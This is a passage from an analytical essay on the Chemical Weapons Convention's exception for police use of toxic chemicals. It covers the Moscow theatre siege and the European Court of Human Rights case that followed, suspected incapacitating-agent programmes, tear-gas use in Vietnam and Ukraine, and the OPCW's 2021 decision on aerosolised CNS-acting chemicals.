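Better care would surely have saved some of them, but nobody knows how many. Such care would also have been hard to provide on the scale needed. The survivors and relatives told the court that Peru had considered using a similar gas during a hostage crisis in 1997 and asked the United States for advice. By their account, the Americans advised against it because 400 hostages would need 1,000 doctors on hand, and Peru dropped the idea.

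### What the European Court accepted and condemned

The European Court of Human Rights applied the right to life in the European Convention on Human Rights, not the Chemical Weapons Convention. That right normally allows a state to use lethal force only when "absolutely necessary". The judges relaxed this test for the storming because the authorities had little time and did not control the inside of the building. They applied stricter scrutiny to the rescue, which the authorities had about two days to plan and which took place mostly outside.

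The judges found for Russia on the decision to storm. The attackers were well armed and said they were ready to die, most of their demands were unrealistic, and the authorities had good reason to fear a massacre. The judges also accepted the use of the gas. They called it dangerous and potentially lethal, but held that it was "not supposed to kill", unlike a bomb, and that it left the hostages a high chance of survival. They declined to decide whether it was lethal force or a non-lethal weapon, and said they could not assess the dose.

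The European Court of Human Rights then found two violations of the right to life, in a judgment that became final in June 2012. The first was the rescue, because evacuation was late, coordination was poor, treatment and equipment were lacking, and the medics were not told about the gas. The second was the investigation. Investigators never learned the gas's formula and did not question most of the officials who had planned the operation. FSB officers sat on the investigating team although the FSB had helped run the operation, and officials had destroyed all the crisis headquarters' working papers.

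The weak point in this reasoning is that the judges treated the gas and the rescue separately. They accepted the gas partly because the hostages had a high chance of survival, which they said depended on the rescue effort. They then found that the authorities had planned the rescue badly. If a gas is acceptable only when good medical care follows, failing to plan for that care should count against the decision to use it.

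A better plan might also have put the surprise at risk. The judges assumed that the FSB had not told the medics about the gas for fear of a leak, and did not blame it for keeping the secret before the storming. But they pointed out that it could have told the medics as soon as it had released the gas, which would have given them more than an hour to prepare. That would have helped them position the victims and send them to the right hospitals, though perhaps not find hundreds of extra doctors and enough antidote.

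### Would an assault without gas have killed more?

Defenders of the operation argue that gas and conventional force together saved most of the hostages, which conventional force alone would not have done. Fidler reports this view without endorsing it, and writes of a "fog of fentanyl" because sceptics could cite the same event as proof that such chemicals are lethal.

The defenders have a serious case. FSB experts estimated that the attackers had explosives equal to about 76 kilograms of TNT, and that detonating them all at once would have killed or seriously injured most of the people in the auditorium. If such an explosion would have killed 700 hostages, an assault without gas would have had a higher expected death toll than the 125 who died as long as the chance of the explosion was above about 18%. Hostages would also have died in the gunfire, so the real threshold would have been lower.

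The survivors and relatives answered that the danger was smaller than the government claimed. By their reading of the experts' report, the chance that one bomb would set off the rest was between 3.7% and 14%, and some of the devices had no batteries or were not connected to a detonator. They also noted that some attackers stayed awake long enough to shoot at the special forces, yet nobody detonated a bomb. The percentages are weak evidence because they concern an accidental chain reaction, and the greater fear was that the attackers would set off the bombs on purpose. The attackers' failure to do so is better evidence, but the judges thought they might have been disoriented or waiting for orders. The authorities also could not have known beforehand that nobody would detonate a bomb.

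Judging the decision properly would require the authorities' own estimates of how many people would die in an assault with gas, in an assault without it, and if negotiations continued. It would also help to know what the FSB knew about the drug's effects on a mixed crowd, whether it had ever tested the gas, and how long it had to think about medical care. Much of this was probably in the papers that officials destroyed. On the evidence that remains, the gas may well have saved lives compared with an ordinary assault, and it would almost certainly have saved more if the rescue had been competent.

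Success in one siege would not show that gas is a good method in general. In *“Nonlethal” Chemical Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Wheelis questioned whether it could work twice, since future hostage-takers could bring gas masks or detonate their bombs at the first sign of gas. Even on optimistic assumptions, he expected 10–20% of those exposed to die.

### Stated intent and measured effect

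Calling a chemical "non-lethal" has no legal effect under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which also covers chemicals that only incapacitate. The ICRC says that no scientific line separates "lethal" from "incapacitating" agents, and that some of the anaesthetics governments have considered are as toxic as some chemical warfare agents.

The label can still affect how people apply the law-enforcement exception. "Non-lethal", in the sense of not intended to kill, describes only a government's purpose. Showing that the type of chemical fits that purpose would require evidence of how many people it kills when police use it on a crowd they cannot examine or monitor, but people easily mistake the label for such evidence.

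The judges in *Finogenov* also considered intent, distinguishing the gas from bombs partly because it was not supposed to kill. A soldier's rifle is not treated as leniently, although by the ICRC's figures it may kill a similar share of the people it hits.

Governments have been careful not to let the label create new duties for them. Fidler asks whether a government should have to use non-lethal weapons before lethal ones if they really are more humane. Under NATO's policy, having non-lethal weapons neither obliges its forces to use them nor sets a higher standard for using lethal force.

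Klotz and colleagues would put the burden of proof on the government by presuming that any new agent is too lethal unless there is convincing evidence that its safety margin for incapacitation in humans is at least 10,000. That figure depends on their curve, and a steeper curve would justify a lower threshold. But the words "types and quantities" seem to require some threshold of this kind. Such a threshold would be very hard to meet, because nobody can ethically test how much of a drug kills people, and results from animals are a poor guide.

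## How permitted police uses spread to weapons programmes and battlefields

Governments have studied incapacitating agents despite doubts about their safety, and the law-enforcement exception gives them a lawful reason to do so. Critics also worry that the exception lets factories keep making chemical munitions and lets police and soldiers keep training with them. They add that it makes a government's intentions hard to check and may get people used to seeing chemicals used as weapons. These worries also apply to tear gas, which armies have used in war far more often than any incapacitating agent.

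### A lawful reason for research

Suppose government scientists are modelling how an anaesthetic would affect a crowd in a closed building. They might be helping the police prepare for a siege, helping an army plan an attack, or working out how to protect people from either. The calculations would be much the same in each case. The law-enforcement exception lets the government say the work is for the police. Without it, the government would have to explain the work as medical or protective, which would be difficult if the aim was plainly to make people collapse.

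Governments accused of seeking such weapons have relied on the law-enforcement exception. The U.S. Department of State's *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2022) describes a 2021 joint statement in which China, Iran, Russia and Syria cited Article II.9(d). They argued that states may "choose their own method of law enforcement" as long as the types and quantities of chemicals fit the purpose. Russia had gone further in a 2018 paper, arguing that the Convention did not regulate police use of CNS-acting chemicals at all. These statements don't prove that any of the four has a weapons programme, but they show that the exception is useful to a state that wants to keep that option open.

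### What is known about five countries

Michael Crowley and Malcolm Dando, arms-control researchers at Bradford University, searched scientific papers, manufacturers' brochures, press reports and government letters for signs of such programmes. Some of what they and others found is confirmed by a government's admission or by physical or documentary evidence. Some is only alleged by rival governments or the press. For much of the rest, the research is documented but its purpose is unclear.

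The only confirmed large-scale use of "calmatives" is Russia's, in the Moscow siege. *Perilous Paths* (Crowley, 2016) reports that Russian scientists have since modelled their use on groups of people in enclosed spaces and studied how possible agents act on receptors in the body. The purpose of this work is ambiguous because it could help in another hostage rescue or in a war. The United States alleges that Russia wants these chemicals for offensive use, but its public report contains little evidence beyond the siege and Russia's resistance to new restrictions.

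China's possession of incapacitating weapons for use against individuals is fairly well documented, partly by the companies that make them. Crowley and Dando cite a brochure from the state arms manufacturer NORINCO, handed out at a Paris security exhibition in 1995, and others from a Chinese factory, available at police exhibitions in Beijing in 2004 and 2006. It is unclear whether China also wants such weapons for war. The State Department reported that scientists at a Chinese military institute had expressed interest in military applications and were making and testing drugs that might be suitable. It concluded only that it could not certify China's compliance, which is weaker than finding a violation. American officials were still raising the same concern in 2025, according to The Washington Times (2025).

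The evidence on Israel comes from a failed attempt to kill a Hamas leader in Jordan in 1997. Crowley and Dando reconstruct the attempt mainly from press reports, so Israel's use of an incapacitating agent is best treated as alleged. The case is also weak evidence about the exception, because Israel has signed the Convention but never ratified it, and an assassination attempt in another country is not police work.

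Iran is the most disputed case. Since 2005, scientists at universities under military control have studied drugs that sedate people or impair their memory, and the State Department notes that some of their published papers mention using such drugs as weapons. One paper refers to the Moscow siege, which is limited but direct evidence that one state's police operation can interest weapons researchers in another. In 2014 a chemistry department at one of these universities tried to buy a sedative in amounts the State Department considered too large for research. The chemistry department had little history of medical or veterinary work.

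The research is therefore confirmed, but an offensive programme is only alleged. Shampaine (2025), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Nicole Shampaine*, told the OPCW on behalf of the United States that leaked Iranian documents supported the allegation. Israel's representative said Iran had spent two decades turning anaesthetics and similar drugs into weapons, and that Israel had bombed a research site for this work in June 2025. FDD's *Countering Iran's Covert Chemical Weapons Program* (2026) collects these claims, but FDD is a Washington think tank that argues further strikes may be necessary, so its reading is not neutral. It also reports allegations that Iranian forces used poisonous chemicals on protesters in January 2026, but the public evidence for these is much weaker.

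The United States had its own military programme during the Cold War, before the Convention existed. After 1997, researchers in the United States, Britain, India and the Czech Republic did work that could have helped to develop incapacitating weapons, though the purpose of that work is ambiguous too. The American and British governments have since declared that they neither possess nor are developing such weapons. In 2015 the American ambassador to the OPCW urged other states to agree that developing them for police use was incompatible with the Convention, a considerable change from the broad exemption the United States had proposed in 1984.

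### Why intent is hard to check

American compliance findings are firmest on matters that can be checked without knowing what a government intends. In 2022 the State Department certified that Iran was breaking the Convention because it had failed to declare chemical munitions it sent to Libya in 1987, a plant that filled such munitions, and its holdings of the irritant CR. The CR was easy to spot because Iran's defence ministry was advertising a personal defence spray that contained it. On incapacitating agents, a much more serious matter, the State Department recorded only "concerns". In its report on Russia, it likewise made firm findings on nerve agents and undeclared facilities but recorded only concerns about drugs.

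Weaker intelligence may explain part of this difference. But if a drug's owner says it is for the police, even good intelligence about the drug and its quantity might not show whether that is true.

Inspections haven't helped either. Any member of the Convention can request a challenge inspection of a suspect site in another member state, but according to FDD none ever has, largely for fear that the accused state would refuse or retaliate with its own request. Inspectors who found a store of sedatives would still have to judge whether the type and quantity suited a police force. While states disagreed about whether police could have such drugs at all, inspectors had no agreed standard to apply.

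### Munitions that police do not need

The evidence on tear gas is clearer, because companies advertise the weapons that spread it. Crowley found Russian companies that had developed mortar shells, artillery munitions and 500-kilogram cluster bombs filled with irritants. The last public information on these dates from 2009, so the weapons may no longer exist. Companies in several other countries, including China and the United States, sell launchers that can quickly cover a large crowd with gas. Crowley accepts that police might sometimes be justified in using a large launcher, but argues that the shells and bombs have no legitimate police use and are therefore chemical weapons. Chayes and colleagues had reached the same conclusion about howitzer shells.

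An army could adopt equipment that a company developed for the police, and somebody could fill that equipment with a deadlier chemical. In 2023 the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board warned that the new systems "increasingly resemble military equipment" and could be filled with other agents, including nerve agents and chemicals that act on the central nervous system. In *Development and use of riot control agents in armed conflict* (2024), Crowley, Dando and Jordt asked member states to set up a process for deciding which devices the Convention forbids.

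One case shows that the existing rule can work. In 2010 researchers found Turkey's state-owned arms manufacturer promoting a CS-filled mortar round at an exhibition in Cape Town, with a range of about eight kilometres, far more than any police force needs. In February 2011 the Turkish ambassador to the OPCW confirmed that the Convention prohibited tear-gas mortar ammunition, and Turkey reported that it had destroyed its remaining rounds. The words "types and quantities" were clear enough for a government to give up a weapon. But the discovery relied on outside researchers at a trade fair, and a less cooperative government might have kept the rounds.

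The idea that police use makes military use seem normal is harder to test. Drawing on reports by the United Nations, regional bodies and campaign groups, Crowley and his colleagues counted at least 95 countries or territories where law enforcement officials violated human rights with riot control agents between 2009 and 2013. At the OPCW, no member state had publicly raised any of these cases by 2016, or publicly challenged the reports that American forces had used tear gas to clear caves in Afghanistan and that Turkish forces had used it against Kurdish fighters. Governments may have kept quiet because they had come to think of tear gas as ordinary, or because they wanted to avoid a quarrel with an ally or questions about their own police.

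### Vietnam and Executive Order 11850

The Vietnam War is a better example of the effect of familiarity, although it came decades before the Convention. In March 1965, after journalists reported that South Vietnamese forces were using riot control agents supplied by the United States, Secretary of State Dean Rusk defended the practice. He said this was not gas warfare, because police forces around the world used the same agents against riots. Officials presented the gas as a way to spare civilians mixed in with fighters. Over the next few years, American troops also used it to clear tunnels and bunkers and to drive enemy soldiers into the open, where guns and bombs could kill them.

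President Gerald Ford restricted the practice in April 1975 with Executive Order 11850, as the United States was joining the Geneva Protocol. The order renounced the first use of riot control agents in war, except in "defensive military modes to save lives", and required the president's advance approval even for those uses. Its examples include countering attackers who hide behind civilians, controlling rioting prisoners, rescuing downed aircrews, and protecting convoys behind the fighting from rioters, terrorists and paramilitary groups.

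The order is evidence that erosion can be reversed, because it ruled out offensive attacks of the kind that had become common in Vietnam. But it kept some military uses, and the Senate protected those when it approved the Convention. Crowley wrote in 2016 that the vast majority of member states regarded tear gas as forbidden in every armed conflict, and that the United States was the only member whose national policy allowed exceptions.

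### Ukraine

On 28 February 2025, two weeks after the OPCW reported on the three incidents in the Dnipropetrovsk region, there was another near the village of Mariivka, on the Dnipro river in the same region. A Ukrainian border guard was watching video intercepted from a small drone when he realised the drone was heading for his dugout. His commander fired at it from about 30 metres away, and it came down and caught fire. Soldiers who went to put out the fire found two gas grenades with the wreckage.

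An OPCW team interviewed six people, compared their accounts with the times recorded on photographs and phone messages, and sent samples to two laboratories. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit* (2025), the laboratories found CS in the grenades and in the soil and plants beside them, and a very small amount on the drone's frame. The OPCW's first visit, described by the OPCW (2024), had produced similar results for an incident near the village of Illinka in September 2024.

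None of these visits determined who was responsible. The OPCW's staff said their task was to establish whether the grenades had been on the front line, and "never to look at where the grenades came from", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*. Meduza reports that the Ukrainian investigation published in November 2026 was the first to link the gas to the Russian military. The investigation relied partly on a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel that shows a grenade falling on Ukrainian troops. According to *Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents as weapons* (Fenbert, 2026), the OPCW confirmed that Ukraine's methods met its technical standards. This supports Ukraine's handling of the evidence but is not an OPCW finding that Russia was responsible. The states that condemned Russia a week later called for the OPCW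 to identify the perpetrators.

There is less public evidence for allegations about deadlier chemicals. In May 2024 the United States accused Russia of using tear gas and chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War (Rozei, 2024, *U.S. Accuses Russia of Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*). FDD states that OPCW laboratories have confirmed choking agents in samples from Ukraine, but the OPCW reported finding the tear gas CS after its visits there.

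#### The number of incidents

Ukraine (2025) told the OPCW in July 2025 that it had recorded more than 9,905 cases since February 2023, and that 2,591 servicemen had sought medical care. By November 2026 it had counted roughly 14,000 cases, including 3,000 in which troops needed medical attention. That is roughly 340 cases a month up to June 2025 and about 250 a month since then. The attacks may have become less frequent, but the later total also covers 2022, and Ukraine may have changed how it counts.

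Laboratories have not tested most of these cases. The three OPCW visits covered five incidents, and Ukraine said in 2025 that the overwhelming majority of cases involved unspecified types of munition. The true number could be well below 14,000, or above it if units fail to report some attacks. Even if only one case in ten were genuine, that would be 1,400 breaches of a rule that almost every state accepts.

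#### Russia's denials

Russia denies using the gas. Its envoy to the OPCW, Vladimir Tarabrin, called the Telegram post behind the 2026 investigation a fabrication from a defunct channel (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*). He also says that Russia regularly gives the OPCW data on Ukrainian use of toxic chemicals, according to the Russian state news agency РИА Новости (2026, *Россия передает ОЗХО данные о применении ВСУ химикатов, рассказал постпред*). In 2024, before its first visit to collect samples, the OPCW described the information from both sides as "insufficiently substantiated".

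The samples have made the denials less convincing, and so has evidence from Russia's own media. Meduza reported in 2023 that a Kremlin-backed news channel had described Russian troops using tear-gas grenades. The United Kingdom (2024) told the OPCW that in May 2024 a reporter for the state broadcaster Russia Today had presented footage of Russian forces dropping a "gas grenade" on Ukrainian troops. Ukraine says that its own forces do not use tear gas. Russia seems very likely to be responsible for at least some of the attacks.

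It is less clear how much the law-enforcement exception contributed. Ukraine identifies some of the munitions as K-51 and RG-Vo grenades, which both contain riot control agents. Since states need not report the size of their police stocks, Russia could have built up a large supply without outsiders noticing any breach of the Convention. But the OPCW did not trace the grenades to a police store, and an army could have ordered them directly from a factory.

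### What tear gas does on a battlefield

The main argument for banning tear gas in war is the risk of escalation, which depends on soldiers confusing tear gas with something deadlier. In Ukraine, if Russia has used both CS tear gas and the more toxic chloropicrin, soldiers in a dugout cannot quickly tell which one they face, and even Ukraine's official records seldom identify the munition. The First World War is the classic precedent for escalation, since armies were using irritants months before Germany released chlorine at Ypres in April 1915.

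Using tear gas in war creates a serious risk of escalation, but does not make it inevitable. The war in Ukraine has not followed that course so far. Ukraine says it has not replied in kind, and the main allegation of a deadlier agent on the battlefield concerns chloropicrin, not nerve gas. The Vietnam War did not lead to the use of nerve gas either, although North Vietnam had no comparable chemical arsenal to respond with.

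The war in Ukraine better supports another reason, which is that gas can cause more deaths in war even if it never poisons anyone fatally. The US State Department thought Russia probably wanted to drive Ukrainian forces out of fortified positions, according to Reuters' *Ukraine war*. Fenbert describes the same tactic, in which gas forces soldiers from their shelters so that attackers can use conventional weapons on them. American troops did much the same in Vietnam. Running from tear gas usually makes a rioter safer but can get a soldier shot, so the gas's relative mildness in police use doesn't show how much harm it will do on a battlefield.

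### How much damage is due to defiance?

A defender of the exception can point out that some of the worst violations were unrelated to it. The OPCW confirmed that Novichok nerve agents had poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England in 2018 and the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020. Western governments blame Russia, which denies both attacks. Syria used chemical weapons on its own people after joining the Convention. No permitted purpose covers these attacks, and tighter wording on tear gas is unlikely to stop a state that is willing to poison people with nerve agents.

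The war in Ukraine supports this objection too. Russia does not claim that its troops were enforcing the law, so it is not using the exception as a legal defence. The exception also does not explain why the OPCW's members have been slow to act. FDD notes that they have not authorised a major investigative mission over Ukraine, but they did not authorise one over the Novichok attacks either, perhaps because Russia would refuse to let investigators in. They have used milder penalties instead. For example, Russia has failed three times in a row to win a seat on the OPCW's Executive Council, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine accuses Russia of systematic chemical weapons use at OPCW session*.

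But a rule can stay clear even when a state breaks it. After the attack on Skripal, nobody argued that police might need Novichok. Member states agreed in 2019 to add the relevant families of chemicals to Schedule 1, and after the attack on Navalny 45 countries put formal questions to Russia under the Convention. Russia did not answer them properly, but the prohibition remained as clear as before, arguably clearer. With incapacitating agents, states spent years disagreeing about whether any prohibition applied. That uncertainty comes mainly from the exception for police use, and it would exist even if every state acted in good faith.

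Tear gas lies somewhere between the two. The ban on using it in war is clear, and Russia's breach looks like defiance. The exception for police probably made the breach easier, because thousands of attacks require mass production and ordinary soldiers who know how to use the grenades, whereas a secret laboratory can make enough nerve agent for an assassination. A ban that also covered police tear gas would have made mass-producing the grenades illegal from the start. Russia might have gone ahead anyway, since according to the United States it was already hiding a nerve-agent programme. Such a ban would also have denied police everywhere a weapon that is less dangerous than a gun when used properly.

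## What states decided in 2021 and what they left open

On 1 December 2021, nineteen years after the Moscow siege, the OPCW's member states decided that police may not use CNS-acting chemicals as an aerosol (a cloud of fine droplets or particles). The vote was 85 to 10, with 33 abstentions. The decision answered the question the siege had raised but left several others open.

### Why it took nineteen years

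At the first review of the Convention, in April 2003, the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board told states that it knew of concerns about new "non-lethal" chemicals and that the science was changing quickly. The OPCW's *Central Nervous System Acting Chemicals* (2017) reprints this advice. Switzerland did not submit its first formal paper on the issue until 2008, according to the *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Heinz Walker-Nederkoorn* (2021). Pakistan was one of the few states to support it then, according to the *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Shujjat Ali Rathore* (2021).

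Some of the states that later backed the decision had been slow to settle their positions. Britain's was still unclear in 2009. In the United States, researchers at Pennsylvania State University had assessed various drugs as possible "calmatives" in 2000, and officials began saying only in 2013 that the country did not develop incapacitating chemicals. Russia's *Questions and Answers Regarding the Proposal to Prohibit the Aerosolised Use* (2021) makes both points. It was written to oppose the decision, but the points are consistent with other sources.

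Australia joined the Swiss campaign in 2014 and changed the campaign's terminology. It thought the word "incapacitants" was limiting the debate and proposed "CNS-acting chemicals" instead, according to CBW Events (2019). The new term described what a chemical does in the body without implying that it merely incapacitates. In 2015, 23 states supported a joint paper, and 39 supported the OPCW's *Aerosolisation of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals for Law Enforcement Purposes* (2017).

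In 2014, the Scientific Advisory Board reported that only 17 of the 59 chemicals declared as riot control agents met the Convention's definition. In 2018, it found that CNS-acting chemicals do not meet the definition either, because their effects usually go beyond temporary irritation of the senses. It added that these chemicals "can have a very low safety margin" as aerosols, for much the same reasons that Klotz and colleagues had given in 2003. The Board then called the technical discussion "exhausted" and saw no value in repeating it.

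By then the main obstacle was the OPCW's habit of deciding by consensus, which allowed a few governments to delay a proposal for years. That habit was weakening by 2018, when a majority voted, over Russia's objections, to let the OPCW's staff identify those responsible for chemical attacks. In October 2019 the United States, Australia, Switzerland and nineteen other states proposed a formal decision and were prepared to put it to a vote if necessary.

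Even then, the OPCW's Executive Council put the matter off three times in 2020. In *Advances in Science and Technology*, Dando listed nine states, including Germany and the United Kingdom, that had supported action in 2017 but had not backed the draft decision by October 2020. Eight voted for the decision in 2021, in the Council, the Conference or both. The ninth, Ecuador, took part in neither vote.

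### The two votes

The proposal went first to the Executive Council, which has 41 members, and then to the annual Conference, where every member state has a vote. In March 2021 Russia asked the Council to postpone the matter again and lost by 27 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The Council then approved the draft by 28 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions and China, Iran and Russia voting against (OPCW, 2021). Senegal, which had abstained on the postponement, provided the 28th vote. The draft needed all 28 because the Convention requires two-thirds of all Council members for a decision of substance.

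Belarus, Bolivia, Cambodia, China, Iran, Laos, Nicaragua, Russia, Tajikistan and Zimbabwe voted against the decision at the Conference in December, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Twenty-Sixth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2021). Syria also opposed it but could not vote. The members had suspended Syria's rights in April because of its chemical weapons. Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, three of Russia's five partners in its military alliance, abstained.

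At the Conference, a decision of substance needs two-thirds of the states present and voting. Abstentions do not count as votes, so 85 of the 95 votes, or 89%, were in favour. If abstentions had counted, the decision would have fallen one vote short. The 85 states in favour were also fewer than half of the OPCW's 193 members.

Many of the abstentions had more to do with procedure than with the chemicals. The State of Palestine (2021) said it abstained on principle and did not object to the effort to prohibit this use. Pakistan sympathised with the aim, but Rathore argued that a shared view would "cease to be an understanding the moment it is put to vote". In *OPCW*, a summary of the session for a network of non-governmental organisations, Quinn (2021) notes that several states said they abstained from votes at the session because there was no consensus. The abstentions are therefore poor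 evidence that 33 governments wanted to keep the option of using these chemicals against hostage-takers.

### What the decision says

The decision, C-26/DEC.10, opens with a summary of the law and the science, followed by five numbered paragraphs. The last paragraph only takes note of a cost estimate.

Under paragraph 1, releasing CNS-acting chemicals as an aerosol "is understood to be inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". The word "understood" matters because the sponsors presented the decision as a statement of what the treaty already meant. The paragraph mentions only use, but the general purpose criterion widens its effect. If the law-enforcement exception does not cover spraying an anaesthetic into a building, a police stock kept for that use is a chemical weapon, and Article I forbids the state to develop, produce or keep it.

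Paragraph 2 notes that the decision does not address the other permitted purposes, such as medicine.

In paragraph 3, states ask the Scientific Advisory Board to keep the science under review, because the understanding rests on "the current state of scientific and technological progress". This is an accurate account of the reasoning, but a government could cite it to justify research into a safer drug, in the hope that states would one day reconsider. The government would still need a lawful purpose for that research, and developing an aerosol weapon for police no longer qualifies under the majority's reading.

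Paragraph 4, the note on munitions, says that munitions and devices specifically designed to cause "death or other harm" by releasing toxic chemicals, including aerosolised CNS-acting chemicals, would be chemical weapons. Switzerland had wanted language on military use, probably because a decision that mentioned only police might have suggested that armies had more freedom. The note also supports the argument about development, because a state that designs a grenade for such a drug is developing a chemical weapon even if the grenade is never used.

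The Council's draft of this note covered devices that release any "toxic chemicals". Russia's ambassador objected in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A.V. Shulgin* (2021) that this would turn the devices hospitals use to give patients aerosol painkillers into chemical weapons. The final version refers instead to the toxic chemicals "specified in subparagraph 1(a) of Article II", which exempts chemicals intended for permitted purposes. Medical drugs fall under that exemption, so the note does not cover the hospital devices.

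The note's phrase "specifically designed" may not cover a launcher built for tear gas that somebody could later fill with a drug, the kind of conversion the Scientific Advisory Board warned about in 2023. A government might also argue that a few hours' unconsciousness is not "harm", although the explicit mention of CNS-acting chemicals makes that argument hard to sustain.

### What it leaves out

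The sponsors chose a narrow rule, which helped them to win the vote but left a good deal undecided:

- **Other forms of delivery.** The decision covers only aerosols. It does not address a dart that injects one person, or the use of drugs in executions. The weapons for use against individuals that Chinese companies have advertised may therefore fall outside it.
- **Other chemicals.** States did not say that riot control agents are the only chemicals police may use, although the ICRC had asked them to. The disagreement between von Wagner and Fidler continues for any toxic chemical that is neither a riot control agent nor CNS-acting.
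- **The meaning of "law enforcement".** The decision gives no help with a hostage rescue during a civil war, or with soldiers policing occupied territory.
- **A definition of CNS-acting chemicals.** The opening text says that they act primarily on the central nervous system, but it gives no list and no test for borderline cases.
- **Reporting.** States have no new duty to declare what their police hold. In 2008 Wheelis had suggested a modest alternative, in which states would voluntarily declare any stocks of incapacitating agents for law enforcement or declare that they had none. The decision does not include even that. When the OPCW's head estimated the extra cost of an earlier draft, the figure was "nil", according to the OPCW (2020).

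The lack of a reporting duty matters somewhat less than before. On the majority's reading, an anaesthetic kept for spraying is now a chemical weapon, so an honest government should have none to report. But a government that says it keeps the same drug for darts still doesn't have to disclose it, and other states and inspectors can't easily disprove that claim.

### Vague terms and ten thousand substances

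Russia mainly complained that nobody could say which chemicals the decision covered. Shulgin told the news agency TASS that there were about 10,000 such substances, many of them used in farming and medicine. Russia's question-and-answer paper argued that the term was meaningless, since anything that affects the body sends signals to the brain through the nerves. On that view, even tear gas, which police also release as an aerosol, might count. Russia feared that states would use the term to make unfounded accusations against one another, and that exporters would need new licences and end-user certificates for ordinary drugs.

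The sponsors had a good answer to the concerns about trade and medicine. The number of CNS-acting substances matters little because the decision covers only one use of them. A farmer or a hospital pharmacist can easily tell whether a product is meant to be sprayed on people during a police operation. The word "primarily" also excludes tear gas, which irritates the eyes and airways, even though the brain registers the pain.

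The Convention's general purpose criterion covers chemicals it doesn't list, so Shulgin is wrong to claim that it clearly names its chemical weapons, such as sarin and mustard. If states had attached a list of forbidden drugs to the decision, a government could have evaded the decision by developing a new drug.

Russia was right that the borderline is vague and that this makes accusations easier. It also sensibly proposed removing from the OPCW's list the 42 declared "riot control agents" that did not meet the definition, some of which it suspected were CNS-acting. But Russia contradicted itself in its paper. It criticised Western research on incapacitating chemicals as contrary to the Convention and praised Germany and Switzerland for limiting their police to riot control agents. Yet it treated incapacitating chemicals as indispensable for its own police, saying that against terrorists there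 was "no alternative to exposure by inhalation" for stopping people quickly and reversibly.

Iran (2021) raised a better scientific objection. It said the sponsors assumed that every CNS-acting chemical has a small safety margin as an aerosol, although some sedatives are less toxic than tear gas. The Board had written only that such chemicals "can" have a very low margin, so the decision is broader than the finding it is based on.

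But a sedative with low toxicity in a clinic could still be dangerous in a crowded theatre, because the problems of dosing a crowd apply to every drug that police might spray into a room. Bulgaria (2022) said nobody had identified a sufficient safety margin for any of these chemicals. The decision in effect puts the burden of proof on governments that want to use them, as Klotz and colleagues had recommended, though it sets no figure for an acceptable margin. Since a wrong guess could kill a hundred hostages, a general ban with regular scientific review seems more prudent than permitting each drug until somebody shows it is dangerous.

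### Can a majority decide what a treaty means?

China, Iran, Russia and Syria also argued that this decision was beyond the Conference's powers. Iran's *Joint Statement on behalf of 4 Delegations* (2021) called it "an ultra vires act" with no legal effect on states' rights. The four said the decision changed the scope of the Convention and so amounted to an amendment. Under Article XV, an ordinary amendment fails if any state votes against it. Shulgin accused the sponsors of using an "understanding" to get around that rule.

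The sponsors replied that the decision created no new legal obligations. Walker-Nederkoorn told the Conference this, and South Korea took the same view. But on the day of the vote, the Swiss government announced in *Understanding regarding the aerosolized use of central nervous system-acting chemicals* (2021) that states had voted for this use to "be forbidden in national law enforcement". Both statements can be true only if the treaty already forbade this use.

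How much the 2021 decision changed depends on the older dispute about the law-enforcement exception. On the strict reading, police could never use anything except riot control agents, so the decision added nothing. On Fidler's reading, police could use an incapacitating agent as a last resort to save lives, and the decision removes that option for aerosols. The sponsors could still answer that the decision only applies the existing rule on types and quantities to what scientists have learned since 2002. It is therefore an overstatement to call the decision an amendment or to say that it made no difference.

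The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets the general rules for interpreting treaties, gives weight to any later agreement "between the parties" about what a treaty means, and to later practice that shows such an agreement. The parties are all the treaty's members, including those who lose a vote. In 2018 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, concluded that a decision by a conference of member states can count as a later agreement if it expresses agreement in substance, whatever the voting procedure. The ten votes against the 2021 decision show that there was no such agreement. In its 2014 judgment on Japanese whaling, the International Court of Justice likewise declined to treat resolutions passed without Japan's support as an agreed interpretation.

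Some treaties do give a majority this power. Three-quarters of the members of the World Trade Organization can adopt a binding interpretation of its agreements. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Conference can decide any matter within the Convention's scope by a two-thirds majority, but no provision states that such a decision can settle the Convention's meaning for states that disagree. The vote therefore probably does not bind Russia, China or Iran to the majority's interpretation. They are still bound by the Convention itself, and a court would have to decide what Article II means from its wording and purpose, with the 85 votes as evidence of how those states read it.

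The vote still matters, although Russia's ambassador in Washington told TASS that it would have no "legal or practical meaning". The 85 states that supported it would find it very hard to defend having such a weapon themselves. The vote also counters the argument that other governments' silence meant they accepted Russia's use of gas in Moscow. OPCW members can penalise a state without its consent, as they did when they suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15. If a government gassed a theatre again, a similar majority could treat that as a breach of the Convention and impose penalties, even if the government insisted that its police had been enforcing the law.

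### Since the vote

The decision has had little visible effect on the states whose conduct worried its sponsors. Many supporters had already given up such weapons or said they had none. Russia announced two days after the vote that it would have no political or practical consequences. In its report for 2021, the U.S. Department of State wrote that the vote was partly a response to concerns about Iran and Russia, and it still listed those concerns. It cited China's part in the joint statement as a further reason for concern about Chinese research. American officials were still raising concerns about China and Iran in 2025.

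The discussions that some supporters had hoped for made little progress. France voted for the decision but, in its *Statement by the Delegation of the French Republic* (2021), asked states to keep talking until they had an "unequivocal and lasting approach". The May 2023 review conference would have been the natural place to do that, but it ended without an agreed final document. The Scientific Advisory Board must return to CNS-acting chemicals in its report for the next review conference, due in 2028 under the Convention's five-year cycle.

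## Exceptions for defence and research in other bans

Armies and scientists also want exceptions to weapons bans. Soldiers need samples of banned weapons to test protective equipment and to practise clearing minefields, and vaccine researchers need dangerous germs. Some of these exceptions have caused little trouble, but one was used to hide the largest known violation of any weapons ban.

### Nerve agents for research and protection

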